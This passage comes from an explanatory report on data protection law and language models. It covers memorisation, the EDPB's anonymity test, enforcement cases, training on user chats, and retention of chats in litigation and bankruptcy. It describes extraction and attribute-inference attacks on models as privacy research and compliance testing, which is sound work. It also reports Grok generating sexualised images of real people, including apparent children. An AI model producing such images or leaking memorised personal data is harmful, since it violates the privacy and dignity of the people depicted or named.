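Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 is also a newer design. But Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, also got about half its claims right on both subjects. That comparison is not exact either, since Gemma 2 2B has roughly twice as many parameters as VaultGemma.

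Ramesh and colleagues also measured how differential privacy affects fine-tuning. They trained GPT-J on Wikipedia articles newer than its original data. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims about AI were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it apparently learned nothing useful about the subject. Human reviewers, who checked a smaller sample at ε = 16, also found more unsupported claims with differential privacy than without it.

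In another experiment, GPT-2 was trained on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that occurred once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that occurred 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn even those. The formal guarantee would be almost meaningless for something repeated 60 times, so the actual protection can be much stronger than the guarantee. But the noise also keeps the model from learning useful facts that are as rare as a private telephone number. The private models often made false statements about what they had failed to learn, which is a problem under the GDPR's accuracy principle when the statements concern real people.

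Differential privacy is most practical for fine-tuning on data about known people when the task depends on patterns that many of them share. For example, a hospital could group its reports by patient and train a model to write follow-up plans. When Szep and colleagues applied differential privacy with ε between 2 and 8 to discharge reports, the model produced names from the dataset over 60% less often, but training was unstable and results varied considerably between runs. Methods applied after fine-tuning, including machine unlearning, were more reliable against an attacker who tried each prompt many times, but they offer no formal guarantee.

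Private fine-tuning also protects only the data used for fine-tuning. The VaultGemma Team warns that the original model may already have memorised personal data from the web, which private fine-tuning does not remove.

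## Whether a trained model is personal data, and what unlawful training leads to

Most language models can reproduce details about at least a few people, but they hold these details in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in readable records. If the weights are personal data, the GDPR applies to anyone within its scope who holds a copy of the model, even a company that never runs it. That company would need a legal basis to download the model, and might have to give it up if the developer had trained it unlawfully. If the weights are not personal data, the GDPR covers only the training, the users' prompts and the model's answers.

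The Court of Justice has not yet decided the question.

### Hamburg's case that models store no personal data

The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the city's data protection authority, argues that a language model contains no personal data at all. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A language model splits text into tokens. It might split the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which says anything about a person.
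2. In training, the model learns which tokens tend to follow each other. That "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would make "Mühe", German for "effort") is a fact about German, not about Mia Müller.
3. Personal data must relate to a person. In the cases the Court of Justice has decided, which concerned IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, for example, the information served to point to a particular person or to something of theirs.
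4. Tokens and the links between them have no such function. It therefore does not matter whether anyone has the means to identify a person.

On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can exercise their rights only over a system's inputs and outputs. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

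The second premise works for a common surname but not for Odile's telephone number, which a model can complete reliably only if it has retained it. The first premise would also mean that an address book contains no personal data, since its letters, read one at a time, carry no information about anyone. The Hamburg DPA answers the related objection that weights are like encrypted text by pointing out that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing can restore all the training data from a model. That is true, but Odile would be harmed even if somebody recovered only her number.

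The paper also argues that extraction attacks do not prove storage. A model may produce a correct detail by coincidence, and an attacker needs expertise, time and the training data to tell the difference. Such an attack may also break German criminal law, in which case it would not count as a means reasonably likely to be used. This argument was fair in 2024 but has since become weaker. In the Enron experiments, prompts containing only blank email headers recovered hundreds of real addresses. Someone who obtains a telephone number can check it by calling, without any training data. The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation also discounts a legal prohibition if there is good evidence that people will break it.

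### The EDPB's two conditions

The EDPB rejected Hamburg's general conclusion in Opinion 28/2024. It says that a model's parameters can "absorb" information from the training data, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, given all the means reasonably likely to be used:

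- that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be "insignificant" for any data subject, so a low average is not enough. A model designed to provide personal data from its training cannot count as anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice.

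National authorities have to judge all other models case by case. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the Opinion and 161 of "may" or "might", and expect the authorities to diverge. They also think the test causes problems for models that answer questions about public figures. General-purpose chatbots probably count as personal data under this test, because almost any of them can give a head of government's date of birth without searching the web, and one identifiable person is enough. The case-by-case assessment is therefore most useful for narrower models, such as one that recognises skin diseases.

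### Any model that can state facts about a person

A broader view is that a model contains personal data whenever it can output facts about a person. California has come close to adopting this view with a 2024 amendment to its privacy law, which says that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote the amendment, found it "fascinating that anyone would contend" otherwise, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

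This view is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish between retaining a fact and guessing it. If someone asks a model when the baker in the portrait gets up, it may answer "before dawn", because bakers usually do. That answer is personal data about him even if it is wrong. But the weights need not contain anything about him, because a model trained without his data would give the same answer.

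VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, takes a middle position and argues that a model contains only the few personal details it has memorised, usually because they were frequent in the training data. It considers these details pseudonymised, with the prompt as the key. This view fits the measurements better than either of the others. However, a key normally protects data because few people have it, whereas anyone can type a prompt such as "Odile Marchetti's telephone number is".

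The three views have different consequences for a company that uses somebody else's model.

| Question | Hamburg | EDPB | Any model that can state facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does storing the model fall under data protection law? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | Yes, if it can output facts about people |
| Does the law cover its answers about people? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can unlawful training affect a company that deploys the model? | No | Yes, if the model retains personal data | Yes |

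The governments dropped a narrower definition of personal data from the Digital Omnibus that would have helped companies that only hold a model. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, warns that attempts to revive the definition continue, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

### Two copyright rulings on what weights contain

In November 2025, two courts considered whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. Both applied copyright law, so their rulings do not settle anything under the GDPR.

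GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over German song lyrics. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the regional court found the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and said it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. The court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its answers as reproductions, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025). The European exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not this memorisation.

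The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The court recognised that training data is hard to remove from a finished model, but left the provider to solve that problem, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains. An appeal is pending.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model does not store Getty's works and that its weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that something can be an "infringing copy" in law even if nobody has made an actual copy,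 according to Tobitt (2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week that Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the same model can retain one work and not another. The Munich court considered particular lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts, while Getty's appeal does not depend on finding a picture inside the model.

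For data protection, the Munich ruling matters mainly because it undermines Hamburg's argument about tokens. The court found that the model contained a copy of the lyrics even though they were spread across its parameters. But the test in copyright law is whether a model contains a recognisable copy, while the test in data protection law is whether it contains information about someone. A model that completely rewords a song may not infringe copyright, but one that rewords the statement that the baker has lupus still reveals his illness.

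The Court of Justice may not clarify even the copyright question soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's articles and the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) argues that training a language model involves reproducing protected works. The Court does not have to follow an advocate general's advice. Szpunar also recommends that it declare the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026).

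### Proving that a model is anonymous

A developer that calls its model anonymous has to be able to prove it. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the accountability principle. The EDPB's list of possible evidence is not binding, but a thorough file would include:

- the sources of the data, with web addresses, and the steps taken to filter each of them;
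- the training method, including any differential privacy and measures against overfitting, which is learning the examples too closely;
- the number of parameters compared with the amount of training data, and an analysis of how this affects the model;
- reports of code reviews and of internal or external audits;
- the results of attacks on the model, stating who ran them, when and how;
- the data protection impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, and the information given to companies that deploy the model.

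Output filters do not stop an attacker who has the weights, so the file also has to cover direct access to the model. The authority may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

#### An invented model with a measured extraction rate

Suppose the Lyon company has trained its customer service model from scratch and wants to publish the weights as anonymous. Before publishing, it runs a newer detector over the training data and finds that its original filters missed the contact details of two million people.

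The company picks 20,000 of these people at random and gives the model the text that preceded each person's telephone number or email address. The model completes the number or address correctly for 40 of them, a rate of 0.2%. The company repeats the test with 20,000 details from posts it never trained on, and the model gets 10 right by guessing. Training therefore accounts for about 30 of the 40 correct answers, or 0.15% of the people tested. At that rate, the figure for two million people would be about 3,000.

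In a further test, the prompt contains only the person's name, and the model gives the right detail for two of the 20,000. At that rate, the total would be about 200 people, although an estimate based on two hits is very rough. These are the most worrying cases, because an attacker needs no access to the original posts.

The company could not call the model anonymous, even though 99.8% of its extraction attempts failed. The likelihood of extraction has to be insignificant for each person, and the test recovered some people's details.

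So the company deletes all the details it has found and trains the model again. If the newer detector has a recall of 90%, it has missed the details of about 220,000 more people. The company does not know who these people are, so it cannot test the model for their details directly. But it can add the details of invented people to the data before training, repeat some more often than others, and see which ones the model reproduces.

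Even if the model reproduces none of 20,000 planted details, the true rate could still be about 0.015%, or 33 of the 220,000 people. This estimate means little unless the planted details resemble the missed ones. The EDPB adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", so the company might persuade an authority if it also trained the model with a strong differential privacy guarantee for each person. Without that guarantee, the claim would be risky for weights that anyone can download.

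A model is not unlawful just because the company cannot prove it is anonymous. The company would have to treat the weights as personal data, rely on legitimate interest or another legal ground to hold and share them, and handle people's requests about their data. For most developers, this is more realistic than trying to prove that nobody can extract personal data from the model.

### After unlawful training

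An authority might find that the Lyon company had no legal ground for using some of the posts, because it had scraped them from a closed support group. For such cases, Opinion 28/2024 distinguishes three situations, according to whether the model retains personal data and who uses the model.

#### The same company uses the model

If the model retains personal data and the Lyon company deploys the model itself, an order about the training can also affect the deployment. For example, if the authority orders the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, the company cannot keep using that data in the model.

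Without such an order, the authority has to decide whether training and deployment serve separate purposes and how far the original breach affects the later use. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the deployment, the breach counts against it in the balancing test. Members of a closed group would hardly expect their posts to end up in a commercial product. National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bars any use of data processed in violation of data protection rules.

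#### Another company deploys the model

If the online shop that received Odile's email deploys the Lyon company's model, each company is responsible for its own processing. According to the EDPB, the shop must appropriately assess whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. It should consider where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. This is the EDPB's clearest disagreement with the Hamburg DPA, which holds that violations in training do not affect whether using the model is lawful.

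How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. For a tool that drafts replies about hive scales, an afternoon's work may be enough. Before signing a contract, the shop could:

- ask for the developer's list of sources and its legal ground for training;
- search for regulators' decisions and court judgments against the developer;
- ask for test results if the developer calls the model anonymous;
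- check which filters the developer has built in, and add its own;
- agree in writing that the developer will report any deletion order and supply a corrected model.

Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act must declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law. The shop may take such a declaration into account, but it doesn't prove compliance.

A small shop cannot audit a model that it reaches through another company's servers, and large developers rarely disclose enough for a customer to judge how they trained their models. The duty is therefore mostly to avoid obvious problems. Jameson and colleagues similarly read it as requiring a deployer to satisfy itself that the developer had not obviously broken the law.

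#### The model is anonymous before anyone uses it

If the Lyon company can demonstrate that it made the model anonymous after the unlawful training, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the original breach does not affect the lawfulness of that operation. The GDPR still applies to personal data that users enter, but the breach does not make processing that data unlawful.

There are two safeguards against a developer benefiting from taking data unlawfully and then anonymising the model. The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous, which is difficult, and the authority can still punish the original processing. The EDPB refers here to the full list of corrective measures, which includes deleting a model, but does not say whether an authority could order the deletion of a model that is already anonymous.

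### What European authorities have ordered

An authority that finds unlawful training can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate, so the authority considers the gravity of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of data and whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

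#### Italy and OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban, as PPC Land (2026) recounts, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after adding notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

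In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, having found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The decision, dated 2 November, also criticised OpenAI's privacy policy, its lack of age checks and its failure to report the data breach. It required OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, as PPC Land and other outlets reported, but did not require it to delete the model.

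The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was no longer the competent authority (judgment 4153/2026, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante's decision (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026).

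The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements from before that date. The court replied that competence must be settled before anyone examines the infringements, so it cannot depend on what kind they are. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not rule on whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm expects that question to pass to the Irish authority.

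The rule spares companies parallel proceedings in several countries. But on the court's reading, a company can move a case to another country's authority by opening an office there during the investigation. The first authority's work may then lead to no decision.

#### Other cases

In April 2025 Italy's Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal ground, its privacy notice and its missing age checks. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. The subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", omits this fine and counts only another Italian one.

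In July 2026 the Garante also fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000. According to the news agency Radiocor (2026), the Garante objected to the company's notices, its late impact assessment and its safeguards for children.

Authorities have also stopped processing without imposing a fine. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August, but Grok remained available. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so people could still run it on their own computers.

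Other authorities and courts have declined to stop training, as the Cologne court did in Meta's case. The orders against Clearview AI concern its database of faces.

### Model-deletion orders in the United States

The FTC has gone further than any European authority. At least six of its orders between 2019 and 2023 required companies to destroy models or algorithms as well as data.

| Year | Company | Conduct that the FTC objected to | What had to be destroyed |
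|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Deceptively collecting Facebook users' data for political profiling | The data and algorithms derived from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition | Face recognition models trained on their photographs |
| 2022 | WW International | Collecting children's data in a weight-loss app without parental consent | Algorithms derived from the data |
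| 2023 | Edmodo | Collecting schoolchildren's data without valid consent | Models developed with the data |
| 2023 | Ring | Letting staff and contractors view customers' private videos | Models and algorithms derived from those videos |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Using face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | The images and any algorithms developed with them |

The FTC treated each model as a product of the company's misconduct and required its destruction so that the company would not profit from data it should not have had. The FTC therefore did not have to decide whether a model's weights contain personal data. Destroying the model deters companies more than a fine that they can treat as a business cost. But it also destroys whatever the model learned from lawful data. That may be acceptable for a photo app's face recognition model, but it would be harder to justify for a general-purpose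 model if only a tiny share of its training data was unlawful.

### How often a model has been withdrawn

None of these European or American orders required a company to delete a large general-purpose model. The models in the FTC cases were small and served narrow purposes, and Everalbum had closed its photo app before the order.

The closest example of a withdrawn language model is Iruda, a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab took offline in January 2021 after people complained about offensive answers and leaks of personal details. Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on private conversations that users of its other apps had uploaded. It announced that it would destroy the model, and South Korea's data protection authority later fined it about 103 million won (roughly $90,000). Scatter Lab launched a new version of Iruda in 2022.

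A developer in the EU can therefore be ordered to delete a model, but there is very little precedent for such an order. The risk is greatest for a model trained largely on unlawful data and kept on the developer's own servers.

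## Handling personal data when the model is in use

The personal data that users enter into a deployed model is often more intimate than data scraped from the open web, because people ask chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages. The company that runs the service also usually has an email address for each user, so it can't argue it has no way to contact them.

### A request from start to finish

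Suppose the online shop now answers customers with an assistant that runs on another company's model. Odile writes that her replacement scale has failed too, and attaches a photograph of her brother lifting the hive. The shop's software looks up her recent orders and sends them to the model provider with her message and the photograph. The model writes a reply, and both companies log the exchange.

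The shop is the controller, and the provider is its processor as long as it only follows the shop's instructions.

| Stage | Controller | Likely ground | Reasonable storage period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Shop | Contract with Odile | Until the shop has settled the complaint |
| Photograph or recording | Shop | Contract for Odile; legitimate interest for her brother | Until someone has checked the fault |
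| Retrieved orders | Shop | Contract | No extra copy after the reply |
| Output | Shop | Contract | As long as the complaint |
| Log | Shop; also the provider, if it keeps a log for its own purposes | Legitimate interest in security and fixing faults | Days or weeks; often 30 days at the provider |
| Reuse for training | Whoever decides to train | Legitimate interest or consent | Until training ends, though the model may retain some of it |

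If the provider trains its own products on Odile's message, it becomes a controller for that training, and the shop needs a legal basis for sharing the data with it.

If Odile mentions her hip again, the shop also holds health data. To use the remark, it would need her explicit consent or another exception in Article 9, because a contract is not one of those exceptions. Asking customers to leave out medical details would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

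Retrieval can expose other customers' data. If the software searches the whole complaints archive for similar cases, it may put another customer's letter into the prompt, and the model may quote it. The shop should restrict the search to Odile's own records before the model receives anything, because a model may not follow an instruction to keep a letter confidential. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend that operators of retrieval systems first test whether an attacker can work out which documents the collection contains.

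If Odile uses a consumer chatbot instead, its provider is the controller from the start. She can paste in her brother's letter without becoming a controller because the GDPR exempts household activity, but this exemption does not cover the provider. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company relies on contract to answer European users, and on legitimate interest to improve its models and to process what these users enter about other people. It relies on consent for some features, such as remembering past chats and training on voice recordings.

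### Training on users' conversations

OpenAI says in *What if I want to keep my history on* that it trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out. Microsoft's Copilot is also opt-out, but in August 2024 Microsoft ruled out training on consumer data from the European Economic Area "until further notice" in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*.

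Anthropic began to train on ordinary consumer chats in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow this, after which they had to choose in order to continue using Claude. Anthropic presents the training as a choice, while heise online's *Opt-out required* presents it as something users have to object to. The switch in the pop-up was already on, so heise online's description is more accurate for anyone who clicked through without reading.

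| Service and date of policy | Training on consumer chats | Storage | What may continue after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2026 and later help pages | On by default | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat, with exceptions | Training on conversations about which the user sends feedback |
| Gemini, June 2026 | On while the Keep Activity setting is on; its predecessor was on by default for adults | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off | Training on feedback; human review for safety |
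| Claude, 2025 change; policy updated July 2026 | The user selects; the 2025 pop-up had it switched on | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Training on feedback and on chats flagged for safety |
| Copilot, undated support pages | On unless the user opts out; see the 2024 exception for Europe | 18 months by default | Product improvement, advertising and security |

The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A provider that switches training on by default in Europe therefore has to rely on legitimate interest and pass the balancing test. That test has to take into account the interests of Odile's brother, who never saw the setting.

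Opting out also covers less than users may expect. If a user clicks thumbs up or down after opting out, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* page. Microsoft's opt-out setting does not stop the company from using conversations for advertising.

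Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. It disconnects them from the user's account first, but the text may still identify the user.

All four providers' settings apply to consumer accounts. OpenAI does not train on content from its business services by default, and Anthropic's 2025 change does not cover its commercial customers.

### A hotel that summarises job interviews

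Suppose a hotel in Lyon interviews forty people for a job at its reception desk. It wants to record the video calls and have a hosted model in the United States transcribe and summarise them. The hotel is the controller and has to settle the following before the first call:

1. **Contract.** The hotel buys a business service. A recruiter who pasted the transcripts into a personal ChatGPT account would be using a service that trains on them by default. Under Article 28, the contract must limit the provider to the hotel's instructions, require security, control the use of subcontractors, and provide for deletion or return of the data.
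2. **Ground.** Consent is weak because a person who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. The hotel can rely on its legitimate interest in accurate notes, and should offer an interview without recording to anyone who prefers one.
3. **Retention.** The hotel deletes each recording once the interviewer has corrected the summary, perhaps after two weeks. It also asks how long the provider keeps security logs and backups. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advises employers to keep rejected candidates' files for no more than two years after the last contact.
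4. **Transfer abroad.** The hotel checks whether the provider has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which allows transfers to certified American companies. If it has not, the hotel can use the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, but must also assess whether American law undermines them. Storage in Europe does not settle the matter if support staff in the United States can open the files.
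5. **Notice.** Before recording, the hotel tells candidates who will receive the data, why, on what ground and for how long. It also mentions the transfer and their rights.
6. **Impact assessment.** Article 35 requires an assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk. Evaluating applicants with new technology probably qualifies, especially because they depend on the employer's decision.
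7. **Human review.** The hotel decides who reads the summaries and what that person can change.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It would apply if the model also gave each candidate a score out of ten and the hotel rejected everyone below seven without anyone reading their answers. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

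The hotel could make such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Necessity would be hard to show for forty applicants, since one manager could read all the summaries in an afternoon. Where the hotel relied on contract or consent, candidates could give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. A manager who approved forty rejections in five minutes would not be providing meaningful review.

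If a hotel uses a model only to summarise information about job candidates and a manager decides whom to hire, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The summary can still mislead the manager, for example by leaving out a candidate's two years on a night desk. The hotel could send each candidate their summary before the manager decides, which takes little effort and catches errors the interviewer has missed.

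The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that evaluate job applicants. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The act already prohibits inferring emotions in the workplace from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The hotel therefore can't have the software rate how nervous a candidate sounds.

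### Facts that nobody supplied

A candidate might say that she swaps shifts every year at Orthodox Easter. A model can guess her religion from this, even though she has not stated it. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic. If the summary describes her as "probably Orthodox", the hotel has created special category data that it has no use for.

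In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model to infer attributes such as age, gender and location from someone's texts. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) tests this by placing the texts between instructions that ask the model for these attributes, then counting how many answers are correct.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), the earlier study of Reddit posts, Robin Staab and others gave nine models the comments of 520 users and asked for eight attributes, including income, education and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was correct about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was correct about 95% of the time. Human readers had inferred the correct answers from the comments, so the test left out attributes that people could not infer, and the percentages would be lower for the average commenter.

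Pictures can also reveal personal attributes, even when they show no people. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports up to 77.6% accuracy in inferring such attributes from Reddit photographs of scenes that might include a desk or a kitchen.

In 2023, the best systems for working out where a photograph was taken were specialised. PIGEON, which Stanford researchers trained on street-level photographs, placed over 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the correct location worldwide. Two years later, a general-purpose model did much better on harder pictures. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 photographs of people in private settings, and the model came within a mile in 60% of cases. Street layouts and front gardens were among the most useful clues. Fifty photographs are too few for a precise rate, but o3 is now an old model,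 so current ones probably do at least as well.

*GEO-Detective* (2025) combines a model with tools for image search and for splitting a picture into parts, similar to how a human investigator would work. The paper also cites evidence that conversations with several turns reveal more about location than a single question does. A test that asks each question once may therefore understate what a persistent user can find out.

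According to *Position* (2025), only 5.8% of published work on privacy in language models concerns the risk of indirect attribute inference, and much of that work deals with older techniques.

The hotel can limit the summaries to experience, languages and availability, and check them for anything the candidate did not say. A provider can store less precise location data. Google, for example, enlarges the area in its activity records until it covers more than three square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users. But this does not alter an uploaded picture of someone's front garden, which may still reveal the location.

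### Generated pictures of real people

Users can also use a model to make false pictures of other people. In late December 2025, users of X began prompting its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok often did so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that the chatbot had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

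Several authorities opened investigations within two months:

- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began one under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026.
- The European Commission followed under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.
- The ICO began investigating X and its sister company xAI on 3 February.
- The Irish Data Protection Commission announced a GDPR inquiry on 17 February. It is examining whether X had a legal ground, built in data protection from the start and carried out an impact assessment.

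The GDPR's household exemption does not cover someone who publicly posts a false picture of a real person, and X is responsible for how it designed the service. It is hard to imagine a user's wish to undress a colleague in a picture outweighing the colleague's interests in a balancing test.

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities published the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). They were particularly concerned about image generators built into social media platforms and about harm to children. They called on companies to build safeguards against misuse, explain what their systems can do, and give people an effective way to have harmful pictures removed. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, signed for the Board, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. The statement creates no new duties, but it makes it harder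 for a company to claim it did not foresee the problem.

In May 2026 the European Parliament and the governments went further and agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. The prohibition is in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR. It covers selling a system to produce such material, selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and using one to produce it, as SCL explains. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

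The clause on safety measures matters most, because providers of general-purpose generators don't market them for undressing people. But it leaves open what counts as reasonable for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove its filters. The prohibition also doesn't cover other harmful fakes, such as a picture of the baker being arrested, which would remain a matter for the GDPR and national law.

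### Stored chats in litigation and bankruptcy

A court order can override a provider's promise to delete chats. In its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, but OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement.

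OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats after removing identifying details, though some users may still be recognisable from what they wrote.

Keeping European users' data under an American order also raises a problem under the GDPR, because a "legal obligation" under Article 6 must come from EU or member-state law. A company in OpenAI's position would have to rely on another ground, such as its legitimate interest in defending itself, and keep no more data than the case requires. OpenAI now tells consumers that it deletes cleared chats within 30 days unless it has de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

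When a company goes bankrupt, its users' chats can also be among the assets sold to pay creditors. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. A Justice Department official and 39 states asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

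The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million on the condition that a court order would move Character.AI users' chats without their further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). In late November, 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to registered minors (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*).

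Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the histories included discussions of self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters, as well as sexually explicit chats. The buyer would also receive IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to flagged users. The states argued that the deal would not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour deletion requests. They also pointed out that Character.AI had told users in the policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

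Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai argues that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and users will keep access to their chats. It also says the transfer will not include under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them.

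Continuing the service is a good reason to move current users' accounts but a poor reason to move the chats of someone who left two years ago. Asking former users first would have been less intrusive. Leaving out minors' accounts only partly answers the states' most serious objection, because some accounts listed as adult may belong to children who gave a false age. The sale also includes Character.AI's models, which may retain details from any chats used to train them. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

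## Answering requests for access, correction and deletion

A chatbot user who wants their data deleted can at least identify their account. People whose details a developer scraped from the web have the same rights under the GDPR, but they usually have no account, and their details may be in the raw scraped data, the training set, the model and the model's answers.

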